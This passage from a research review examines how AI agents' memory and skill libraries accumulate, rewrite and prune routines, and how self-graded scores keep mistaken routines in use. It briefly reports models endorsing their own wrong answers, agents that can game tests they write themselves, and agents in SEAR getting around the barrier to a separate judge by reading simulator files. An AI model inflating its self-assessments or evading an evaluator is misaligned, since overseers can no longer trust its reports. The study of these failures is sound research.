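A milder case comes from the physical robot, where each task started from the previous task's program and notes. While learning to push a block, Claude Fable 5.1 decided to keep 20 cm away from the robot's other arm, although the system required only 12 cm. The agent never tested this margin, which carried over to a task of standing cups upright and caused one of the program's three failures there.

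Perhaps the most useful experiment in the study gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries written by other models. On RoboLab, it scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own, 60.6% with one written by Opus and 55.7% with one written by Kimi-k3. For each task, GPT-5.6-sol received the other model's library as it stood just before that model attempted the task, so it never saw a saved solution to that task. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether the gripper was holding anything. In the failures that the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6-sol reused numerical settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed.

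GPT-5.6-sol could therefore use good skills well, but the skills that had built up in its own library lowered its score. This result is based on one library from each of the other two models, so we can't tell how often a borrowed library would help.

### What repeated rewriting does

Copying keeps a routine roughly as it was, so variation in libraries that rewrite what they store comes mainly from refinement. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which a model turns past runs into general written lessons and revises them as new runs arrive.

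Their clearest experiment used puzzles in which the agent must work out how one coloured grid becomes another and write a program that makes the same change. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers had it go through the same 19 one at a time, with the correct solutions available, and rewrite its lessons after each. After ten passes, it solved 52.6% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one.

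The fall from 100% is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to get right. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the model averaged 70.0% with the single update and 55.8% with the repeated updates. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer measure of the damage. On these, the model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the updates and 38.5% after ten, a drop of 20 points overall.

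In the first of those passes, average accuracy barely changed, but the model failed to solve 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs, although it had been able to solve each of them without memory. To average 55.1% overall, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made the agent more reliable on some puzzles while steering it away from the solution to others.

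On new tasks, performance usually rose before it fell. In a simulated online shop, lessons from 8 past runs gave a success rate of 64%, and lessons from 128 gave 20%, the same as no memory. The pattern also appeared when the researchers gave four stronger models full control over their own memory for 400 puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. GLM 5.2 returned to its starting level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below its own. Measuring from the highest point of a noisy series exaggerates the later decline, but that probably does not fully explain drops of 10 to 22 points.

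Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update, to find out which part of the process was responsible.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
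| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%. The paper identifies rewriting as the most damaging step, and removing only that ability raised accuracy by about 21 points. But hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones helped about as much, raising accuracy by 20 points. A model that reads its earlier lessons while writing the next will carry their mistakes forward, even if it never edits them. Hiding the old lessons no longer helped when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of every one.

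In one test, GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson about a single task 50 times. The task was to recolour the largest object, and the first version of the lesson mentioned "max size". The fiftieth referred only to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying what to measure. In another run, the first lesson in memory after 200 puzzles was to copy the grid before changing it, which applies to every puzzle but doesn't help solve any of them.

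When a rewrite removes the conditions for using a routine, the routine seems to apply more widely. In these tests the agent saw every lesson each time, so vague lessons did not appear more often than specific ones. In a library that retrieves routines by description, they could.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the original runs and writing general lessons only when there is a good reason to, rather than after every task. When they let the model choose, it filled its memory with original solutions and wrote few lessons. It generally did better than a model that had to summarise everything, but no better than one that could not summarise at all. Updating on 32 puzzles at a time instead of one also raised accuracy under forced rewriting from 43% to 59%.

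The advice won't suit every library. The original runs in the main puzzle experiments were all short, correct programs. Long unedited logs worked poorly in the tests by Zhao and colleagues and in plan caching. An agent's own runs also contain errors, and a library of unedited runs keeps them, as happened when EHRAgent added everything.

### Changes made for a reason

When EHRAgent follows a bad example, the error enters the new case unintentionally, much as biological mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. But when a model refines a routine, the change usually has a purpose. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a library in which each skill comes with a prediction of what should happen when the agent uses it. If the outcome is different, the system revises the part that was wrong. *SkillForge* (2026) gives a model an existing skill and the tasks on which it failed, and asks for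 an improved version. The new skill enters the library on trial, with a generation number one higher than its parent's.

Directed changes can improve a routine much faster than random ones, since most random edits to a working program would break it. However, they can make the number of descendants, a reasonable measure of an organism's success in biology, misleading for routines. *SkillForge* chooses which skills to rewrite from those with middling fitness scores, f, with probability proportional to 1 − f. A skill with a fitness of 0.4 is therefore twice as likely to get a new version as one with 0.7, so having many descendants in this system mostly means that the original skill needed repair.

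A model can have a reason for changing a routine and still be wrong. In one of the puzzle runs, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a line that recurred in the failed programs as a deliberate technique and wrote detailed instructions for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects". No puzzle in the set worked that way. A random copying error is unlikely to produce such coherent instructions, and their coherence makes the false lesson harder to recognise.

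The puzzle experiments therefore suggest that an informed editor will not reliably improve a library. GPT-5.4 had the correct solution at every update, and the lessons still got worse. Its standard procedure did not compare each new version with the old one before replacing it. A trial period provides such a check if the scores during the trial are accurate.

### When a rewritten routine is still the same routine

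Zhang and colleagues traced how one lesson changed by having the model record which earlier entries each new entry came from. The first version was for puzzles that contain a large frame. The agent had to find the frame, erase it and everything outside it, keep the objects inside, and in some cases mirror them. A later version replaced the mirroring with recolouring the objects, and the last version replaced the recolouring with moving them a fixed distance. The wording of the steps for finding the frame barely changed.

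The last version descends from the first and keeps most of its text, but an agent that relied on it would no longer know to mirror anything. Whether the original lesson survived depends on whether we judge by its ancestry, its wording or what it enables the agent to do.

Copying and altering routines affects any count of survivors. In a hypothetical library of ten routines, four are unchanged after a month, and the agent has edited three under their old names. It has merged two more into a single routine that keeps one of their names. It has deleted the tenth, after using it on a task and saving the result as a new case with nearly the same code.

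| What counts as surviving | Survivors out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| The text is unchanged | 4 |
| The name is still in the library | 8 |
| At least one descendant is in the library | 10 |

The same month gives a survival rate of 40%, 80% or 100%. Real systems differ in ways that raise or lower the figure. *Selm* (2026) has separate operations for editing, adding and deleting skills. If a model edits a skill, it counts in the records as a survivor. If the model deletes the skill and adds a corrected version, the change counts as one loss and one arrival, although the library ends up with the same contents.

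*SkillVine* (2026) keeps every version of the library in a graph that links each one to its parent, so the system can recover content that later updates overwrote. Because nothing disappears from such a store, a skill can count as surviving only if it is in the version the agent uses. In SEAR, newer versions had replaced between 96 and 133 skills in each lineage. Whether these replacements count as extinctions or routine updates depends on the definition.

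The definition also determines what happens to a routine's record. If an edited routine keeps its parent's use count and utility score, those numbers reflect the parent's performance, and a harmful edit could go unnoticed for a long time. If both are reset to zero, even a clear improvement starts behind older routines, and that early gap can decide the outcome, as in the urn model.

Systems need some record of where each routine came from to handle copied and altered routines well. Li notes that any method that can return to an earlier version has to store which version replaced which. Merging complicates these records, because a merged routine has several parents, whose scores may differ.

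To study why some routines last, it may be better to track particular features than whole routines. A vague description can survive ten rewrites while the procedure beneath it changes completely, and a count by name would then show one long-lived routine even though only the description had lasted. In the puzzle lesson, the steps for finding the frame lasted through every version examined, but the instructions for handling the objects inside were replaced each time. Distinctive names, such as the identifiers in SEAR, can be traced from a note into the programs that reuse parts of it, even if the agent has renamed the routine.

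## How self-graded scores keep mistaken routines in use

Whether an agent keeps using a copied error depends largely on the score stored with it. Xiong and colleagues kept wrong results out of a library by comparing each result with the correct answer, but deployed agents seldom have correct answers to compare against. For example, a company that uses an agent to read supplier invoices usually doesn't already know the right totals. A supplier may eventually complain about an underpayment, but by then the agent may have reused the faulty routine for weeks.

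The usual substitute is a self-grade, a utility score that the agent or a related model gives without seeing the correct answer. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) describes a typical design for agents that use websites. After each task, the model reads its action log and the final state of the page, then labels the run a success or a failure. It then writes up to three lessons, which are strategies to repeat if it labelled the run a success and mistakes to avoid if it labelled it a failure. A false "success" can therefore turn a mistake into a recommended strategy. On a set of online shopping tasks, the model's labels were right 72.7% of the time.

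The memory still raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate across 684 web tasks, from 40.5% without memory to 48.8%. When the researchers replaced the model's labels with correct ones and flipped a share of them at random, success hardly changed between 70% and 90% label accuracy. But random flips are a mild kind of error. A model that misreads a page while doing the task will probably misread it again while grading, so its wrong labels should mostly be failures marked as successes.

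### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study this kind of error. They define the bias of a stored memory as

b = r − U

where r is the self-grade and U is the true utility, which the researchers know but the agent does not. In the simplest case both are 0 or 1. If the invoice agent enters the total before tax and marks the task as done, then r = 1, U = 0 and b = 1.

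They use the name Echo Gap for a combination of two conditions. Wrong memories must have a positive average bias, and among the wrong memories, those with the most inflated scores must also be reused the most:

Cov(b, n) > 0 when U = 0

where n is the number of times the memory influences a later task. The second condition makes the Echo Gap more than ordinary overconfidence, because it links the size of an error in grading to how much that error matters later.

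A system that ranks memories by their scores meets the second condition almost automatically. A wrong memory has U = 0, so its bias equals its self-grade, and the system retrieves memories with high grades more often. The paper reports a positive association in such banks but gives no figure for it. It is harder to determine how much extra influence an inflated score provides.

### Ranking and trust

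Asadolahi and colleagues treat a memory's influence as the probability that the system retrieves it multiplied by the trust the agent places in it. An inflated score can raise either factor.

For ranking, they assume that the chance of retrieving a memory with score Q is proportional to exp(Q/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the system favours high scores. At a low T, it nearly always picks the memory with the highest score. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule of the same form and shows that it is the best way to choose past cases when the agent should keep some variety in its choices as well as seek high rewards. The derivation assumes that the rewards are accurate.

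Suppose a bank holds 90 correct memories with a score of 1 and 10 wrong ones with a score of 0, and T = 0.5. Each correct memory is then exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely to be retrieved as each wrong one, and the wrong ones get 1.5% of retrievals. If self-grading raises all the wrong memories' scores to 1, their share rises to 10%, 6.75 times as much. In general, inflating the scores of wrong memories by b multiplies their share of retrievals by at most exp(b/T).

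This bound can be misleadingly large. At T = 0.1 it is about 22,000, but the wrong memories in the example still get only 10% of retrievals because their original share was almost zero. As long as no wrong memory outscores a correct one, inflation can at worst make ranking by score as bad as picking at random. The theorem also compares two fixed banks, so it shows how much influence wrong memories gain at one moment, not that the gain grows over time.

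Trust matters even if retrieval ignores scores completely. The researchers' main test used an agent that answers questions by writing queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. For each question, it retrieves the four most similar past cases by embedding alone. It also shows the model the grade stored with each case, and the model may rely more on a case marked correct. If τ(Q) is the trust that a score of Q produces, inflation multiplies the influence of a wrong memory by

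τ(b) / τ(0)

Systems that rank stored cases only by similarity are still vulnerable to inflated scores whenever they show those scores to the model. For example, if the model copies 60% of the retrieved cases marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong, falsely marking a bad query "correct" makes the model three times as likely to copy it, even though the system retrieves it no more often.

### How often models approve their own mistakes

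The researchers had three models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4 endorsed 41%. The problem was therefore not limited to one company's models or to small ones. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method for establishing the correct answers differed between them. None of the three models is current.

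The figure for Claude may be too low. Claude had endorsed 144 of the 300 answers used to test corrections, and only 15 of those 144 were right. The correlations in the paper imply that 16 of the 300 answers were right in total, so Claude had endorsed 129 of the 284 wrong answers, or 45%. The paper does not explain why the two figures differ.

Adjusting every score in the same way can't repair such a bank. If a right answer and a wrong answer both have a score of 1, any formula that uses only the score will give them the same new score. Any repair needs evidence about the individual memory beyond its score.

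### Why more judges did not help

The obvious source of evidence is another model. Asadolahi and colleagues had several verifiers check the same 300 answers and lowered the scores of the memories that each verifier rejected. They measured success by how well the scores in the memory bank correlated with the truth. The correlation started at 0.22.

| Verifier | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grading bias | Bank's correlation with the truth after correction |
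| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Claude, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A verifier that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

With outside evidence, the correction reduced the number of trusted memories from 144 to 21 and kept all 15 correct ones. Removing the same number at random would have lost about 13 of the 15. None of the other verifiers did nearly as well, and GPT-5.4-nano made the bank worse. When all three GPT models approved an answer, it was right only 21% of the time.

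The paper explains these results by the independence of errors. Suppose a system moves each stored score part of the way towards a verifier's score. Some of the verifier's error repeats the self-grading bias, and β measures how much. The rest, η, is unrelated noise. With the best step size, the correction removes this share of the variance in the bias:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(b))

If the noise has half the variance of the bias, a fully independent verifier (β = 0) can remove 67%, one with β = 0.5 can remove 33%, and one with β = 0.9 can remove only 2%. The formula from Asadolahi and colleagues thus implies that partial independence allows partial repair, and that a verifier is useless only if it repeats the bias in full. This is a weaker requirement than their claim that independence is necessary for repair.

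The experiment can't separate shared bias from lack of knowledge. The questions were very difficult (the agent got 16 of 300 right), and the GPT models may not have been able to answer them either. Repeated answering by Claude had almost no correlated error but still achieved little, because its results were barely related to whether an answer was correct. The verifier with outside evidence did better on both measures, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

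Other evidence suggests that shared errors are a problem even for panels of fairly accurate judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

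9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on less than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

But different model judges do not always make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested two reviewers from different model families on lessons drawn from customer service tasks. Each reviewer could see the company's rules, four complete attempts at the task, and the tools' responses. Of the proposed lessons, 80% were correct, compared with 96.5% of those that both reviewers approved. Requiring both approvals also removed 18% of the correct lessons.

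One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If their errors were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons, and both approved 12%. Their errors were nearly independent, most likely because the reviewers had something to check the lessons against, whereas the GPT models relied on recall alone. The paper does not report how many lessons were tested, so the closeness to independence may be partly luck.

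### The write-back model

Asadolahi and colleagues also model the loop that Xiong and colleagues called error propagation. They write p for the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

e = e₀ + κp

up to a maximum of 1. Here e₀ is the error rate when the trusted memories are all correct, and κ is how much wrong memories increase it. The agent endorses a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones. Among the newly trusted memories, the share that are wrong is therefore

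eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The researchers estimated e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90 from the SQL agent's records. The value of ℓ means that the agent endorsed about three-quarters of its wrong queries, a much higher rate than in any of the factual tests.

Starting from a clean bank, the agent gets 32% of its answers wrong. It endorses 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so endorsed wrong answers make up 0.32 × 0.76 = 0.243 of all answers and endorsed right answers make up 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612. This means 28% of the new trusted memories are wrong. If the whole bank had that composition, the agent's error rate would rise to 43%, and 39% of the next trusted memories would be wrong. That share would rise to 43% and then 44% in the following rounds, and settle at 45%. The researchers observed 42% in the real bank.

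This match is weaker support for the model than it seems, because all four estimates come from the same run as the 42%. The fitted line for e has to pass close to the run's average error rate, about 46%, and this rate together with ℓ and s already gives 42%. The researchers also estimated κ from the share of all retrieved memories that were both wrong and trusted, while p counts only trusted memories. Using the first measure throughout lowers the prediction to 41%.

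The 28% figure is for an agent that only ever sees correct examples. The real bank's share of wrong answers is about half as high again, but that gap can overstate the harm done by feedback. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the same questions wrong. If it had graded itself the same way, about 43% of the answers it endorsed would have been wrong, roughly the same share as in the real bank. Wrong memories may well have caused extra errors, but the right ones seem to have prevented about as many.

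It is also unclear how much of κ reflects real influence. The agent's error rate rose from 32% when none of the four retrieved memories were wrong and trusted to 61% when all of them were. But similar questions tend to be difficult for similar reasons, so if the agent got all of a question's nearest neighbours wrong, that question was probably hard to begin with. The slope remained positive within each of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty, which partly answers this objection. However, it rose from 0.38 to 0.44 when the researchers recalculated it using the eight nearest memories, although the agent had read only four of them. If only the memories it read had mattered, the slope should have stayed about the same.

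The paper warns that with a large enough κ, the loop could lead to a bank in which every trusted memory is wrong. That state would last only if an agent with only wrong memories got every answer wrong, which requires e₀ + κ to be at least 1, and here the sum is 0.70. If every trusted memory in this bank were wrong, 66% of the next trusted memories would be wrong, then 53%, and the share would keep falling towards 45%.

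Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their agents answered questions from a store of records, wrote each answer back, and never deleted anything. Of 220 runs that started with 90% of the records false, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly true one, and eight in between. The models became more likely to copy a false claim as more of the retrieved records repeated it, so a small early lead for true or false records tended to grow. A filter that admitted only answers consistent with the store made matters worse because it protected the false majority.

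Those agents retrieved records at random. Ranking the records by embedding changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points, so the result may not carry over to ordinary libraries. Still, it raises the possibility that the 42% in the SQL bank is an average of some groups of similar questions whose memories are nearly all wrong and others whose memories are nearly all right, though an even spread over all kinds of question would give the same figure. An agent facing a question from one of the bad groups would have little chance of finding a correct example.

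### Lowering the inflated scores

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested whether correcting the scores improves the agent's work. They used all 1,534 development questions from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, and counted an answer as correct if its query returned the same results as the reference query. One agent had no memory, and another had the self-graded memory. A third used the researchers' correction, LUCID, which changes a memory's score from correct to wrong if its query shows one of three warning signs:

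- it crashes, runs out of time, or gives different results when run twice;
- it returns nothing for a question that should have an answer;
- it searches for a name or other text that does not appear in the question, which may mean that the agent copied it from another case.

LUCID needs no correct answers and no further calls to a model, and it leaves the stored query itself unchanged.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Mean |
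| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

In the two runs, which put the questions in different orders, LUCID beat plain self-grading by 1.9 points in the first (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Because the two agents differed only in their stored scores, this comparison is the best evidence that agents trust memories because of their scores. It also avoids the confound that similar questions are similarly hard.

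Self-graded memory beat no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. The paper gives no interval for this gain, but if it is about as uncertain as LUCID's, chance could explain the result in either run. Even so, the inflated scores did not make this agent perform worse than one with no memory, and the results from *ReasoningBank* are stronger evidence of the same pattern.

LUCID misses most wrong memories, but 90% of those it flags are wrong. Demoting flagged memories helps on average when the share of flags that are right exceeds h/(g + h), where g is the gain from demoting a wrong memory and h is the loss from demoting a good one. This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 80% when the loss is four times the gain.

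Part of LUCID's benefit may come from the warning signs themselves, which give the system information about each query that the self-grader missed. An agent without memory could also use this information to fix a query before answering. The experiment did not test such an agent, so the value of correcting old scores remains uncertain.

Other researchers also use evidence that does not come from the model's own judgement. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines agents that write down why they failed and then act on false explanations in later attempts. When a program extracted the signs of failure from the log, instead of the model being asked for a diagnosis, the notes mentioned the correct object 86% of the time, up from 0%. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), which concerns scripts for chip-design software, warns that agents can game tests they write themselves.

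External checks need protection too. In SEAR, Wang and colleagues found that some agents got around the barrier between them and the separate judge, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

### What keeps an error going

A wrong lesson can cause an agent to repeat a mistake. Zhu, Qi and colleagues took customer service tasks for which the system had retrieved a lesson that presented an error as correct. They ran each task with the lesson in place, removed or corrected, with 60 runs of each version. The agent repeated the error in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the corrected one.

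The 30% shows that part of the persistence comes from the model itself. An agent prone to a mistake will sometimes repeat it even with an empty library, and if it also tends to approve that mistake, it will save the mistake again. A wrong routine can then appear to survive in the library when the model is reinventing it.

An error can also return through the logs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule leaves behind the records of the tasks it influenced. If the agent later draws general lessons from those records, it may write the same rule again. They found associations between old and new rules that fit this explanation, but the associations don't establish how often it happens. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored both logs and rules did worse than those that stored only logs.

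These studies explain how mistakes can persist without being useful, but they don't show that particular routines persist because of their own features. The SQL agent never deleted memories, so they all lasted equally long and could differ only in influence. A wrong query gained trust because the model that wrote it also approved it. Asadolahi and colleagues note that inflation varied between topics, but they did not test which features of an answer made approval more likely.

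Suppose that some incorrect queries in a library carry the comment "checked against the schema" and other, equally incorrect ones do not. If the comment makes the grader more likely to approve a query, and the agent copies the comment along with the query, the comment would help itself spread. Something similar happened in EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s, where one rule credited itself with discoveries made by other rules. To detect such an effect in a modern library, researchers would have to compare equally correct routines that differ in one such feature, and check whether later copies keep both the feature and the higher grades.

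## How pruning rules decide which routines survive

In a library with a pruning rule, a wrong routine can gain influence over the agent and also outlast a correct one. For example, the system may keep a wrong query that was used often or graded highly and delete a correct one that the agent has rarely needed.

### Why libraries have to forget

The case for deleting stored routines predates language models. In the 1980s, a planning program called PRODIGY learned control rules to steer its search towards promising options and away from dead ends. At each step, it checked whether every stored rule applied to the current situation, so each new rule slowed down every step, even when the rule was irrelevant. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated that a rule should be kept only if its total benefit outweighs the total time spent testing whether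 it applies. When learned rules fail this condition and make a program slower, researchers call it the utility problem.

Minton later turned the condition into a formula, which Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, give as

utility = application frequency × average savings − match cost

Suppose a rule applies on 1% of steps, saves 200 milliseconds when it does, and takes 3 milliseconds to test at every step. Its utility is 0.01 × 200 − 3 = −1 millisecond per step, so the planner would be faster without it. If the rule applied on 2% of steps, its utility would be +1 millisecond per step.

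PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it worked and discarded rules that took more time to use than they saved. In a *Book Review* of Minton's account of the system, Zito-Wolf (1991) reported that it typically kept only about 20% of its rules and solved problems two to three times as fast with them. The estimates were less reliable when rules overlapped, because PRODIGY could attribute some of the savings from good rules to ineffective ones. According to *COMPOSER*, which describes a later system built on PRODIGY, treating the rules as independent could leave the planner up to ten times slower than before learning.

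Searching a store of embeddings takes little compute, so in a modern library the main drawback of a useless routine is the space it takes up in the model's context. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational agent that held 675 entries but showed the model only five at a time. Every outdated or redundant entry could displace a useful one, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 58% as conversations passed 100 turns.

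Some pruning rules delete content for security or legal reasons, regardless of performance. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may have stored passwords, malicious instructions, or personal data that someone has a legal right to have erased. They tested their deletion system on records from a China Mobile customer service assistant. It removed all the content they classed as hazardous and kept "more than 70%" of the high-value content, so it may have deleted nearly 30% of the content worth keeping.

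### Cases that nothing else can replace

PRODIGY could delete any rule and still solve the same problems, because it could search for solutions from scratch. Smyth and Keane saw that this was not true of case-based reasoning, an older kind of AI that solves each new problem by adapting a stored solution. A purely case-based system has no other method, so if it deletes the only case that resembles a problem, it can no longer solve that problem.

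A case's coverage is the set of problems that the system can solve by adapting it. A case is pivotal if no other stored case can solve its problem, and auxiliary if some other case covers everything it covers and more. Support cases come in groups with the same coverage, so keeping one from each group preserves that coverage. The footprint deletion rule removes auxiliary cases first, then members of the largest support group, and pivotal cases last.

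Footprint deletion was tested on a small program that valued houses. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and had room for 75. By the end, it could solve 80% of the problems when it deleted cases by Minton's formula, 86% when it deleted them at random, and 100% with footprint deletion. Pivotal cases are usually outliers that the program seldom needs, which may be why a formula based partly on frequency did no better than random deletion. Only 27 of the original 50 cases were necessary: 20 pivotal ones and one from each of seven support groups. When the library had room for just over 25 cases, footprint deletion preserved about 90% of the program's ability, and the other two rules preserved about 60%.

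Footprint deletion assumes that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems. Leake and Wilson (2000) object in *Remembering Why to Remember* that a compact library with wide coverage does not always perform well, especially when some problems are much more common than others.

Agents based on language models fall somewhere between PRODIGY and the house-valuing program. A model can usually rewrite a lost plan, but it can't work out again that a particular supplier sends every invoice twice. The pivotal routines in an agent's library are those that contain this sort of information.

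### Deleting what the agent has not used

The simplest pruning rules come from computer caches, which hold copies of frequently needed data in fast storage. When a cache is full, a least-recently-used rule removes the item that has gone longest without use, and a least-frequently-used rule removes the item with the fewest uses. Removing the wrong item causes only a short delay, because the original is still in slower storage. The plan cache of Zhang and colleagues is similar, since the expensive model can write a deleted plan again. But a routine deleted from a skill library may have been the only copy.

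The two rules fail in different ways. Suppose the invoice agent has room for 50 routines and spends a week on 50 unusual documents, saving a new routine for each. A least-recently-used rule would replace the whole library, including the routine the agent used every day until that week. A least-frequently-used rule would keep the daily routine but delete most newcomers before they could build up a record. It would also keep routines that the agent used often years ago.

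Xiong and colleagues tested a mixture of the two on the three agents from their study of admission rules. Every 200 tasks, EHRAgent deleted any case it had not retrieved since the previous check. The other agents checked every 300 tasks and deleted cases with no more than one retrieval. This made the libraries 60 to 85% smaller and lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The result is not very surprising, since a case the agent has stopped retrieving no longer affects its answers, and deleting it can do harm only if the agent would have needed it later.

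### Deleting what has failed

The same study tested a rule based on outcomes. Once an agent had retrieved a case at least five times, the system deleted the case if the average score of the tasks that had used it was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for EHRAgent with the strict evaluator. Each run used the same kind of evaluator for admission and deletion, either the strict one with the correct answers or the coarse one without them.

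| Evaluator | Deletion rule | EHRAgent (final cases) | AgentDriver (final cases) | CIC-IoT Agent (final cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict | By use | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict | By outcome | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict | Both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Coarse | None | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
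| Coarse | By use | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Coarse | By outcome | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse | Both | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

With the strict evaluator, deleting by outcome raised accuracy by about four points for EHRAgent and the CIC-IoT Agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to removing misleading cases, which closely resembled a new task but did not lead the agent to a similar answer. With the coarse evaluator, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

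The agent finished with more cases than it did without deletion, so a shortage of examples can't explain that fall. It had started with 100 cases, so the coarse evaluator must have approved at least 1,015 of its 1,200 answers, compared with 983 in the run without deletion. Yet the number of correct answers fell from about 728 to about 637. One explanation is that the rule removed cases that led to answers the evaluator rejected, including correct ones, and kept cases that led to answers it approved. This was a single run, but sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

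Deleting by use count was safer with the coarse evaluator, since it never lowered performance by more than about a point. The count at least doesn't contain the evaluator's mistakes.

Even an accurate evaluator can delete good routines if it judges them on only a few uses. Suppose it deletes any routine whose success rate is below 0.7 after five uses. A routine that succeeds 80% of the time has a 26% chance of being deleted, because it may succeed three or fewer times. A routine that succeeds 60% of the time has a 34% chance of passing. The system can still delete the weaker routine later, because it repeats the test as more results come in, but a routine that has already been deleted has no chance to recover.

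### Deletion by vote

*Selm* combines outcomes with votes. An earlier agent, ExpeL, also used votes to manage its written lessons. After a batch of tasks, a model reads a selection of the logs and can vote skills up or down, and each vote changes a skill's confidence score by one. Each skill also has a utility score, which moves after each batch 40% of the way towards the average reward on the tasks for which the agent retrieved the skill. The system retires a skill if its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence falls to zero.

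In practice, votes probably decide most retirements. A skill with a utility of 0.44 would fall below 0.05 only after five batches in a row with no reward. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the system retired three skills, all because of their votes. Utility also barely distinguished the remaining skills. Three ordinary skills from the final library had utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44, though one had a confidence of 4 and the others had 2. Skills that the agent retrieves for a similar mix of tasks will have similar average rewards, whatever each contributes. A vote can reflect the log's evidence about each skill, but it depends on the model's judgement and can repeat the errors of a self-grade.

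The system puts the names of retired skills in a "graveyard", a list of up to 50 names that the model may not use again. Without this list, accuracy on a spreadsheet benchmark fell from 56.5% to 50.4%, which suggests that the model tends to rewrite bad skills after they are removed. The list blocks only exact names, so the model can still write the same skill under a new name.

### The Darwinian Memory System

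The most elaborate of these rules belongs to the Darwinian Memory System, which Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, built for agents that operate phone apps. A planning model divides each task into smaller ones, such as saving a recording. The system stores the taps and keystrokes that completed each smaller task, and replays them when a similar one comes up. When the library is full, it ranks the stored routines by a survival score:

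S = [ln(1 + n) + V] × 1 / (1 + exp(β(Δt − H))) × 1 / (1 + γK)

The first factor increases with use and has a logarithm similar to the one in Bhardwaj's formula. Here n is the number of times the agent has reused the routine. V is a bonus of 1, equivalent to about 1.7 uses, that gives recent routines a grace period. Without it, a routine the agent had never reused would score zero.

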